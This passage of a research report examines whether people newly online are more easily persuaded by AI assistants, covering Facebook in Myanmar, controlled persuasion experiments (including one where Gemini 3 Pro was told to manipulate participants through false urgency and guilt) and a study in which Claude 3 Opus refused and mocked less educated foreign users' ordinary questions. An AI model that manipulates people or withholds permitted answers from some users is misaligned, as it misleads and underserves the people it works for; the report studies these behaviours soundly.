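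Better moderation would have removed some of the army's posts, but nobody knows how much violence that would have prevented. The 2012 attacks are a reason for caution, since they took place before cheap SIM cards gave most people access to Facebook. But the violence of 2017 was far worse. Facebook may have contributed to the difference, but so did a much larger army offensive.

There is less direct evidence about ranking algorithms, which decide what each user sees first. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) argues that posts that provoke anger and fear tend to get more reactions and therefore more prominence. Amnesty International went further in 2022, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya. It drew partly on leaked company documents, including a 2019 document in which an employee wrote that virality, recommendations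 and optimising for engagement helped hate speech to flourish.

An employee's general view of Facebook is good evidence that the company knew of the problem, but it does not measure what happened in Myanmar in 2017. Outsiders still find amplification hard to measure. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes months of monitoring that failed to produce reliable data on it because platforms disclose too little. Its researchers did notice that new accounts that searched for terms related to religion or ethnicity soon received recommendations for hateful posts.

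The remaining explanation is the users' inexperience. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) notes that most people in Myanmar were still developing the skills they needed to judge information online. Thet Swei Win, who ran a group promoting social harmony there, blamed a lack of "internet literacy". These are informed opinions, and someone whose first web page was a Facebook feed might plausibly not suspect that a celebrity page belonged to the army. But BSR based its assessment on documents and on consultations with Facebook staff and about 60 other people and organisations. It did not test whether newcomers were more likely than experienced users to believe the posts.

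Even experienced users would have struggled to identify the network, because investigators did so by examining shared administrators and internet addresses, which readers cannot see. People also had reasons unrelated to the internet to believe the posts, since the state had presented the Rohingya as foreigners for decades. Opinio Juris mentions a study that linked Facebook to violence against refugees in Germany, where most people had used the internet for years. Hatred on Facebook can therefore probably contribute to violence even among experienced users, although inexperience could still make matters worse.

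A better test would compare people in Myanmar who joined Facebook at different times but saw the same posts, after allowing for age, schooling, religion and earlier attitudes. Only Facebook is likely to have the records for this, and in 2018 it told the UN mission that it could not provide data on the spread of hate speech in individual countries. The mission called Facebook's role "significant" but did not settle how far posts had led to violence and discrimination. Its written conclusion is easier to defend than the stronger claim its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had made in March of that year. He said that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018).

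Assistants could combine the same four problems. A government could quietly run a friendly assistant in a language its developer barely monitors, and the developer could train it to keep people talking. Teaching newcomers to be careful would address only one of these problems, and Myanmar gives little reason to think it is the most important.

### Remedies, eight years on

The legal cases have moved slowly. Facebook preserved data from the accounts it removed in 2018 and began giving some of it to UN investigators in 2020. Proceedings over the army's conduct were still under way in 2026 at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, and the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals.

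Rohingya refugees sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in California in December 2021, asking for more than $150 billion. No court appears to have held the company liable. Amnesty argued that Meta owed the Rohingya compensation whatever the courts decided. Refugees had earlier asked Meta to pay for an education project in the camps in Bangladesh, but the company refused, saying that it did not directly engage in philanthropy.

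Facebook's moderation has improved since 2017 but is still patchy. Human Rights Myanmar collected 232 hateful posts on Facebook between August 2025 and July 2026, more than half of them about the Rohingya. After a month, either Facebook or the users who posted them had removed 57 per cent. Human Rights Myanmar reported the other 100 through the ordinary complaints process, using accounts with no visible connection to the group. Facebook took down three, then another 13 on appeal, which left 84 posts online, or 36 per cent of the total.

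Many rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report. Human Rights Myanmar thinks software may have closed some cases automatically at a deadline, but could not confirm this. The posts were not a random sample, and the group decided which ones counted as hate speech, so the percentages may not apply to hate speech in general. They are still discouraging, because Facebook had received years of warnings about this country and this minority. A company that has just released an assistant in a small language will usually know much less about what can go wrong.

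### Zero-rating and the argument over Free Basics

Facebook's hold on new users also depended on the price of data. In 2013 it started Internet.org, a project to bring more people online, and in 2015 it renamed the project's app Free Basics. Customers of participating mobile operators could, without paying for data, use Facebook and some simple websites on subjects such as health, jobs and weather. These websites had to meet Facebook's technical rules, and everything else used paid data.

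The case for Free Basics was that some internet is better than none. Zuckerberg compared it to a public library, which is useful even though it does not hold every book. By Facebook's own count, half of the people who first came online through Free Basics were paying for the full internet within 30 days, so the free service may have worked as an introduction for many of them. But without a comparison group, the figure does not show how many would have paid for data anyway.

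Critics replied that Facebook was choosing what poor people could see, and that the websites it left out would struggle to compete. Users also had to pay to check a claim on another site, as they do with a zero-rated assistant, and newcomers may not have known which sites were worth paying for.

The main dispute over the service was in India, where Facebook launched it in February 2015 with the operator Reliance Communications. When the telecoms regulator asked for public comments on such schemes, Facebook urged its Indian users to send a ready-made message supporting Free Basics. The regulator complained that these messages did not answer its questions. The episode shows how a company that provides internet access can also use it to persuade people, even about its own regulation.

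On 8 February 2016, India's telecom regulator banned operators from charging different prices for data depending on its content, except in emergencies. One of its reasons was that most Indians were not yet online, so operators that offered selected content cheaply would shape newcomers' whole experience of the internet. Facebook then withdrew Free Basics from India. The same rule would probably prohibit a data package that exempted only ChatGPT from data charges, but it would not stop an operator from giving away subscriptions to an AI assistant.

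Internet use in India kept growing after the ban. Later in 2016 Reliance Jio, a separate company, entered the market with months of free data, and prices fell sharply. Hundreds of millions of people have since come online with cheap access to the open internet. But Jio's investors were willing to lose a great deal of money to win customers, and a small, poor country that bans zero-rating cannot count on finding such a company.

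Free Basics accounts for only a small part of Facebook's dominance in Myanmar. It launched there in 2016, when Facebook was already popular, and closed the following year. Facebook had become popular mainly because of cheap SIM cards and phones that came with Facebook already installed. A ban on zero-rating would have left both in place.

### The Marubo and the satellite dish

The Marubo, an Indigenous people of about 2,000 in the Brazilian Amazon, came online even more suddenly. In September 2023 they began to receive Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, through antennas paid for by an American donor. Before that, remote villages had communicated mainly by amateur radio. Some Marubo already owned phones, though, which they used on visits to the city.

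A New York Times reporter visited the Marubo for a long report published in June 2024. People told the reporter that they could now call for help after a snakebite, coordinate with other villages and talk to relatives far away. They also complained of teenagers constantly on their phones, gossip, scams, violent games and strangers contacting children. One leader worried about young men sharing pornography. Marubo leaders had responded by allowing internet access only for two hours in the morning, five hours in the evening and all day on Sunday.

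Parents in New York would recognize much of this. The report consists of interviews and observations from a few villages, with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the Marubo were easier to persuade or mislead than other people. The limits on access do show that people can notice some of the harms within months and act on them together. These limits were probably easier to impose because each village shared an antenna. It is harder to switch off a village's internet when everyone has their own mobile connection.

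Foreign media soon distorted the story, and more than 100 websites claimed that the internet had made the tribe addicted to pornography. The Times published a second article saying that the claim was false and that its reporter had seen no sign of such addiction. Editors and readers with a lifetime of media exposure had accepted a claim that the original article did not make, perhaps because it matched what they already expected of people new to the internet.

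In May 2025 the Marubo filed a defamation suit in a Los Angeles court against the Times and two of the outlets that had repeated the claim, TMZ and Yahoo. They argued that even the original report had portrayed them as unable to cope with the internet. The Times denied this and defended its reporting.

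## Controlled experiments on persuasion by AI

In experiments, researchers can write an AI assistant's instructions, randomly choose who talks to it and measure what changes. None of this was possible in Myanmar or the Amazon. Since 2025, such experiments have established that one conversation with an assistant can change people's minds, often by more than a skilled human persuader can. But most participants take online surveys for money, so the results are much better evidence about persuasion in general than about people newly online.

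### Measuring the effect of a conversation

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to talk with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and the rest to do something else. Everyone rates the statement again, and the effect is the average difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings.

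The comparison group is necessary because people may change their answers without any persuasion, for instance by thinking harder the second time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), this group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so that every participant had a conversation. The other participants, all in the UK, discussed one of ten British policies for a median of 14 minutes. AI persuaders moved them by about 13 points. Someone who would have rated a policy at 40 after the neutral chat would, on average, have rated it at 53 after talking to an AI that supported it.

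No published experiment appears to have estimated this effect separately for newcomers and experienced users, as measuring added vulnerability would require.

### Persuasion by volume of facts

An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), used about 77,000 participants to test what makes an assistant persuasive. Packing answers with factual claims had the largest effect. Tailoring the message to the individual or using a larger model added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

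Lin and others reached a similar conclusion about facts in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), which reports experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. Assistants changed voters' preferences mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Personalisation seemed to be the most effective strategy in a first analysis, but a further experiment found no significant difference between personalised and unpersonalised assistants.

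The 2026 experiments tested AI against increasingly capable people. The laypeople in the second row of the table were the best of 1,154 who had competed in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and were paid to research the issues for about eight hours.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
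|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12.

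Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. These are comparisons of group averages, so they don't prove that each extra claim wins people over. Participants also seemed unable to tell when a persuader was wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

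If British adults barely notice false claims in a conversation, even though most have presumably seen advertising and political campaigns all their lives, people newly online cannot be much worse at noticing them. Newcomers could still be more vulnerable if they are more willing to change their minds in response to what they hear.

Newcomers who use an assistant by phone call may also hear fewer claims. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes at an ordinary speaking pace, and few callers would listen to six answers of that length in a row. But even when the AI was slowed down, it still moved people by almost 10 points.

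AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). This does not establish that less informed people changed their minds more, because they may have been less persuaded by the humans. Knowing about British policy also differs from having experience with persuasive media.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

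Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically insignificant 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. But a person who consults an assistant every day could hear the same case many times, and the experiments did not test whether repetition makes the effects last.

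### Google DeepMind's experiments in three countries

Few experiments on AI persuasion include people in poorer countries. One exception is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. In each country, some participants considered public policies, some investments and some health supplements.

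About a third of participants read a set of information cards. The rest exchanged at least five messages with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative techniques, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt. In the other half, they told it not to deceive people or invent information.

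The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments measure how much more persuasive a conversation is than a slanted card. The model could have persuaded people even if the result were zero.

Participants could then act on what they had discussed. Those who had discussed a policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments, could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. Those who had discussed investments could stake a bonus on their chosen strategy, and those who had discussed supplements could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

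Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if a participant began on the opposite side from the cards or model and crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as strengthened if a participant who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half the remaining distance towards full agreement. For example, someone who started at 60 had to reach at least 80. The percentages below, calculated from the published counts, combine the three countries.

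| Outcome | Cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped view on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Flipped choice of investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Flipped choice of supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to a policy campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked a bonus on the investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up some bonus for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

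The model was most effective in finance, where it clearly beat the cards on both measures in the table. On policy, it flipped more views than the cards did, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the manipulative version flipped significantly more choices than the cards. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users. Participants also found the model repetitive on health, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safety restrictions on the subject may have made it less engaging.

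In the policy experiments, the model was about as persuasive with instructions to use manipulative techniques as without them, although an automated count found such techniques in 30.3 per cent of its messages with the instructions and 8.8 per cent without. People changed their beliefs less in conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt. This does not prove that the appeals backfired, because the model may have used them more when people resisted.

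### India compared with Britain and the United States

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed significantly from each other in only five of 12. In health and policy, Indians were more likely to commit to an action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs.

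The greater willingness to act among Indians does not necessarily mean they are easier to persuade, because the comparison includes everyone in each country, even people who only read the cards. The paper's appendices report the model's effect relative to the cards only for all three countries combined.

Suppose 40 per cent of Indians donate after reading the cards and 45 per cent after talking to the model, while in Britain the figures are 10 and 20 per cent. The model has raised the donation rate by 5 percentage points in India and 10 in Britain, so the Indians in this example would be less vulnerable to it. A comparison of overall donation rates would suggest the opposite, because Indians donate far more often.

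Differences between the tasks could also have affected the overall rates. Indian participants considered different policies and investment funds, and giving up part of ₹180 may not feel the same as giving up part of £3. A participant who already agreed with the model could sign a petition without having changed their mind.

Even a larger effect in India would not show that inexperience caused it. Participants came from crowd-working platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. They had to find the study, follow written instructions and keep up a typed conversation, which would exclude many people with a first phone. An Indian crowd worker may well have more internet experience than the average British adult. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's own summary, also cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour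 in the real world.

DeepMind has released the materials for its experiments, so other researchers could adapt them for people newly online. Researchers could also use DeepMind's data to calculate the model's effect within each country and to compare people with different levels of AI literacy. But participants answered the questions about AI literacy after the conversation, so the conversation may have influenced how competent they felt.

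Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, came closer to the right comparison between countries. They recruited people from online survey panels in the US, India and Singapore and showed them genuine photographs with false captions. Some participants then talked to a fact-checking chatbot, which took them through the evidence step by step. Others received links or a written explanation, and a control group in each country received no correction.

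Immediately after using the chatbot, people were slightly better than the control group at telling true claims from false ones, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later this advantage had gone. The researchers found no sign that the change over the week, relative to the control group, varied between countries (p = 0.77). However, one analysis found a clear decline in India, and the samples in each country were too small to rule out moderate differences. The test also covered only how quickly the benefit faded, so it doesn't show whether people in some countries were easier to persuade in the first place.

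### Does familiarity with AI make people more cautious?

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that, among 407 people in the UK, those who knew more about AI followed its advice more, which suggests that experience with assistants doesn't teach people to be careful. Participants read about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services, and participants decided whether to approve this budget. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided again.

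Of the participants who had first approved the budget, between 54 and 60 per cent now rejected it, depending on the assistant's style. Those who rated themselves as more familiar with AI were more likely to finally side with the assistant, after controlling for their first decision, personality and how often they used chatbots. But they rated the assistant's competence lower than others did, and their confidence in the experts did not fall significantly more.

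People familiar with AI assistants may have become used to acting on their suggestions, even with some reservations. But self-ratings can also measure confidence more than knowledge. Yazan and colleagues note that people who do worse on objective tests of AI literacy are more receptive to AI, and suggest that participants who felt knowledgeable may have overrated their ability to judge the advice.

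The experiment also had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, and none that decided again without an assistant, so some participants might have changed their decision anyway. There was no correct answer about the imaginary budget, so changing sides was not necessarily a mistake. Only seven participants had never used a chatbot, far too few to show how beginners respond. The result is still a good reason not to assume that newcomers will become more cautious just by using assistants.

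### Vaccine chatbots in China and elsewhere

Health researchers have tested chatbots on a wider range of people, but usually to find out whether the chatbots promote vaccination, not whom they persuade most easily. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,671 parents of girls at middle schools in Shanghai and in urban and rural parts of Anhui, an inland Chinese province. The girls were eligible for a vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer, but their parents had to pay for it.

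The researchers randomly chose 90 of 180 school classes and gave the parents access to a chatbot for two weeks, with a reminder every four days. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and drew on information from Chinese health authorities. By the end, 7.1 per cent of these parents had got their daughter vaccinated or made an appointment, compared with 1.8 per cent of parents in the other classes. Most had only made an appointment. About 81 per cent of the parents with access had used the chatbot, which implies a persuasion rate of roughly 7 per cent, though some of the effect may be due to the reminders.

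The share of parents who said they were willing to vaccinate their daughters did not rise compared with the other group. But nearly three quarters had been willing from the start, so the chatbot may mainly have helped them act on an existing wish, as the family-planning broadcasts in Burkina Faso did for some women. Parents with the chatbot were also far more likely to consult a health professional (49 per cent against 18), so in this case the assistant led people to a second source instead of replacing it.

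Rural parents seemed to respond most. Those with the chatbot were 8.8 times as likely to vaccinate or make an appointment as rural parents without it, while the ratio for the whole sample was 3.9. The rural figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 28. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the gap between rural and other parents could plausibly be due to chance (p of about 0.13).

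Rural parents also differed from parents in Shanghai in ways other than their experience with media. Rural mothers, for example, were less likely to have had the vaccine themselves. Rural parents were not necessarily new to the internet, since schools recruited parents partly through online groups.

Other vaccine trials provide less information about AI assistants. A study of social media users in Kenya and Nigeria, listed in PoliSciData's *Update Information*, found that a chatbot that addressed people's concerns increased their intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. People who intend to get vaccinated do not always do so, and the sample left out people who had not yet joined social media. In Argentina, a two-way chatbot raised vaccination rates more than a one-way reminder did, according to The Communication Initiative's *A Behaviourally Informed Chatbot Increases Vaccination Rates in Argentina*.

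A trial of COVID-19 vaccine chatbots in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore had mixed results that varied by population, according to the Vaccine Confidence Project's summary, *Evaluating the effectiveness of multilingual COVID-19 vaccine chatbots*. The trial ran in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* explains that users could type a question or browse a list of common ones. The results may therefore not apply to current assistants, which can respond to almost anything.

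### Designing the missing experiment

The simplest experiment to measure added vulnerability has four groups, or cells: newcomers and experienced users, each divided by lottery between a persuasive conversation and a neutral chat. In symbols,

added vulnerability = (N1 − N0) − (E1 − E0)

where

- N1 and N0 are newcomers' average final ratings after the persuasive and the neutral conversation;
- E1 and E0 are the same averages for experienced users.

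Such an experiment needs many people, because the estimate of added vulnerability combines four averages, and chance affects each one. If each group contains n people and their ratings have a standard deviation of σ, each average has a variance of σ²/n. The variances add up to 4σ²/n, so the standard error of the added vulnerability is 2σ/√n.

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference D at the 5 per cent significance level, D must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting D equal to 2.80 × 2σ/√n and solving for n gives

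n = 4 × 2.80² × σ²/D²

With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 3 points,

n = 4 × 7.84 × 625/9 ≈ 2,180

or about 8,720 people in all. A difference of 3 points would be nearly a quarter of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found for AI. Detecting a 3-point effect in newcomers alone, without comparing them with anyone else, would take only 1,090 people in each of two cells, a quarter of the total. This may be one reason why so many studies measure an effect and so few measure how it differs between groups.

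DeepMind's policy experiments included 1,024 people in India and 1,217 in the UK. If about 40 per cent of participants took some action, such as signing a petition, then by the same method researchers could reliably detect a difference in effect between the two countries only if it was about 12 percentage points or more.

Adjusting for people's initial ratings could greatly reduce the number of participants the missing experiment needs. If initial and final ratings had a correlation of 0.8, for example, each cell would need only about 785 people. But newcomers to surveys may use a 100-point scale less consistently, which would weaken the correlation.

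If neighbours share phones and discuss the conversations, the neutral group might hear the persuasive case second-hand. Researchers could avoid this by assigning whole villages to either the persuasive or the neutral conversation, but people in the same village tend to give similar answers, so each extra person adds less information. With 20 people per village and a correlation of 0.05 between their answers, the required sample would rise from 2,180 to about 4,250 people per cell. Hou and colleagues planned for a correlation of 0.05 within school classes but found 0.113.

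Recruitment would matter as much as sample size. Online panels cannot supply newcomers, so interviewers would have to find them in person. Before participants talked to the assistant, interviewers would ask when they first went online and how much radio, television and advertising they had been exposed to. Both groups should use the same kind of phone and speak to the assistant in their own language. The researchers should also check that everyone understood the assistant, because newcomers who could not follow its argument might appear resistant to persuasion.

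Matching people on age, schooling and income could still miss other differences between those who came online early and late. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a lottery to give some people without a phone a handset and data a year before the others. They would then run the persuasion experiment on both groups just as the second group received its phones. Inexperience with the internet would be randomly assigned, much as radio ownership was in Burkina Faso. A year online is not equivalent to decades of exposure to advertising, so a null result would not rule out an effect of longer experience.

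The experiment should also include sound advice and weak arguments, on subjects where a mistake would do no harm, to find out whether newcomers respond more to both or only to one. Testing this with the same precision would take about 35,000 people, four times as many as the basic experiment, because it compares two estimates of added vulnerability.

Lasting differences would be even harder to detect. If only 14 per cent of the effect remained after several months, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 3-point difference would shrink to about 0.4 points, and detecting it would require more than 100,000 people per cell. It would be more practical to let both groups use the assistant for months, with some of them encountering the persuasive case repeatedly, and compare their beliefs at the end.

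## Interviews and field studies of new users with AI assistants

Researchers have interviewed many of the people whom the missing experiment would need to recruit. Most of them asked what these people thought of AI, and few tested whether AI changed their minds. The interviews, mainly from India, suggest that some new users trust AI very readily. This trust can do more harm when the answers are poor, and tests of the assistants indicate that some people get worse answers than others.

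### Readiness to trust

Most earlier research on attitudes to AI had taken place in communities sceptical of it. For *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459. In the survey, 79.2 per cent indicated that they would accept AI decisions. The researchers coined the term "AI authority" for a system's power to influence what people do even when there isn't adequate evidence of its capabilities. They found that users had faith in AI, forgave its mistakes, blamed themselves when things went wrong and felt grateful for its help.

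Self-blame may be the most troublesome of these attitudes, because people learn to be careful with a source partly by noticing its mistakes. If a farmer gets bad advice and concludes that she asked the question badly, she doesn't learn that the assistant can be wrong.

But people can approve of AI in a survey and still not be persuaded by its advice about their own fields. Accepting a machine's decision can also be sensible if the alternative is an official who expects a bribe. The survey took place before ChatGPT existed, and it covered Indians in general rather than newly online users.

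Community health workers are more likely to encounter AI through their jobs. India has more than a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), village women with two to four weeks of training who advise families on vaccines, pregnancy and contraception. Before language models became common, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues studied how health workers in rural India saw AI health apps in *It cannot do all of my work*. According to a summary by Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) in *We Are Tired of Explaining*, the workers knew little about AI and were fairly open to it, but often thought its results were infallible.

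For a later study, *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed health workers who had tried a prototype that predicted jaundice in newborns and explained its predictions. However, Sehgal and colleagues report that workers widely misread even simple visual explanations. Explaining how an assistant works may therefore do little to correct a newcomer's mistaken idea of it, unless someone checks how she understood the explanation.

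ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, describes research in rural Uttar Pradesh in which health workers trusted AI diagnostic tools almost unconditionally. One said the app could be trusted because it was a machine. When asked what they would do if an app gave a wrong diagnosis, 12 workers said they would keep rechecking with the app until it gave the answer they expected.

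ICTworks treats this as uncritical trust, but a worker who repeats a test until the app gives the result she expects may be trusting her own judgment over the app. If so, her praise for machines is a poor guide to how she would respond to a diagnosis that surprised her.

### Do experienced users understand assistants better?

New smartphone users can be quite skilled. In *Sophistication with Limitation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues interviewed such users from low-income communities in rural and urban India. They found people creating their own media, studying remotely and learning job skills, but also found a poor understanding of basic features such as accounts and passwords.

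Experienced users misunderstand chatbots too. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports interviews in the United States and India in which people often assumed that chatbots had read and understood the sources they linked to, and therefore that the answers matched those sources. This assumption limits what links can achieve. Maharashtra's farming chatbot shows its sources, for example, but a farmer who never opens them may just find the answers more convincing.

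*The Decision to Verify* (2026) tested how trust affects people who use a chatbot to look up information. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more or considered themselves more familiar with them were less likely to reach the right answer. Digital literacy helped people find it. When the chatbot was right, trust improved accuracy, and some participants relied on the chatbot too little.

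The result for familiarity resembles that of the British experiment on flood barriers and has the same weakness, since people rated their own familiarity.

### An assistant's voice in someone else's hands

Some people will hear an assistant only because a health worker plays it to them. Sehgal and colleagues came across this possibility while studying 20 community health workers (ASHAs) from 12 villages in Rajasthan, with an average of 13 years in the job. Someone playing a woman worried about family planning phoned each ASHA unannounced. Each ASHA then gave an interview and tried a chatbot designed for practising such conversations.

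In the calls, the ASHAs often did not address the woman's social or financial worries. Instead, they went back to health risks, denied that there was a problem, promised unspecified help or listed contraceptive methods with little explanation. Less often, they addressed the worry or left the decision to the caller.

Several ASHAs wanted to use the chatbot outside training, by playing its audio to families or asking it clinical questions. It was not meant for either use, though *ASHABot* (2024) describes another assistant that answers health workers' questions. An ASHA who has spent years explaining the same thing to a sceptical mother-in-law would understandably welcome a second voice that can repeat it as often as needed.

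The family, however, might mistake the recording for independent expert advice. The ASHA would have chosen what to play, and she is paid for each sterilisation client she counsels, motivates and follows up. The family would not learn about that payment from knowing how phones or chatbots work.

The ASHAs only suggested playing the recording to families, so the study does not show that families would believe it. The ASHAs may also have been unusually comfortable with technology, because the researchers recruited them through a non-profit that supports ASHAs in the area. The calls lasted minutes, whereas an ASHA can normally return to a family many times.

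### Worse answers for some users

An assistant can give two people different answers to the same question, whereas a radio broadcast is the same for every listener. The assistant's answers can therefore harm one person more than the other, even if both are equally easy to persuade.

Suppose two women each follow an assistant's advice 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it is right. The assistant answers 95 per cent of the first woman's questions correctly but only 85 per cent of the second's. Out of 100 questions each, the first woman acts on four wrong answers and the second on 12. Both respond to advice in the same way, so the difference comes from the assistant's accuracy and not from any added vulnerability in the second woman.

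In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether assistants treat users this unequally. They put a short user biography before multiple-choice questions and sent both to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3. One invented user, Alexei, described in broken English his simple life of fishing and mending old cars in a Russian village. Of the questions, 1,000 covered school science and 817 came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions.

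The clearest comparison used pairs of user biographies that had the same hobbies and similar wording but differed in how much schooling the user had. The table gives the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more schooling | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less schooling | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
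| Iranian, more schooling | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less schooling | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude did about as well for the educated Iranian as for the educated American. It scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the educated one, and 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the educated one. GPT-4's scores hardly changed in this comparison, but with another set of biographies it scored two to three points lower for less educated users than with no biography.

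Llama's results are harder to interpret. Its accuracy fell with every biography, and the educated American got worse answers than the less educated one. Much of the drop may be due to the extra text before the question. Comparing answers given with a disadvantaged user's biography to answers given with no biography, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues do for many of their results, can therefore exaggerate the effect of being disadvantaged.

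Refusals to answer were part of Claude's problem, and they also counted against its accuracy. Across both tests, it refused 10.9 per cent of questions from foreign users with little schooling, compared with 3.6 per cent with no biography. It refused educated foreigners (3.8 per cent) and less educated Americans (3.0 per cent) about as often as it did with no biography. GPT-4 almost never refused to answer.

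Claude knew the answers, since it gave them to other users who asked the same questions. When the user from the Russian village asked when ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question had nothing to do with fishing, cars or folk music and suggested talking about those instead. The researchers judged that 43.7 per cent of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1 per cent for educated users. Some of these replies imitated the user's broken English.

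Refusing to answer a woman's question about ovulation leaves her no better informed, though it doesn't give her a false belief. The refusal still influences her if she concludes from it that the subject is improper, and ridicule may stop her from asking again.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause. Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already think. Training may also have discouraged models from giving information to people who seemed likely to misunderstand it. The researchers did not test either explanation.

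The biographies were also caricatures, mostly written by an AI, and few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. Real users reveal their background more gradually, through spelling, vocabulary and what they ask about. But many assistants now store facts about their users, which can add up to something like a biography.

### Have newer models improved?

The three models are now old. MIT News' *Study* still described them as state of the art after the researchers presented the paper at a conference in January 2026, but developers have since replaced them several times. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on current models. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) asked GPT-4 and a Llama model for career advice on behalf of users with different identities. Neither model refused anyone, although their tone varied. This suggests that refusals depend heavily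 on the model and the subject, but GPT-4 was also outdated by then.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests that people had written in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They then gave 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 open-weight models. The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but their answers tended to be badly organised when the request was, and to use a limited vocabulary when the request did.

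The researchers rated fluency on several scales from 1 to 4, including content, vocabulary and spelling. Each extra point on one scale raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, so moving from the lowest level to the highest on that scale would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. By comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points.

Some of this gap is probably unavoidable, because the less fluent translations sometimes lost part of the meaning and a human helper would also struggle with an unclear request. But a human would probably ask what the person meant, and the test scored only the model's first reply. Another model scored the replies, and its ratings correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of two people.

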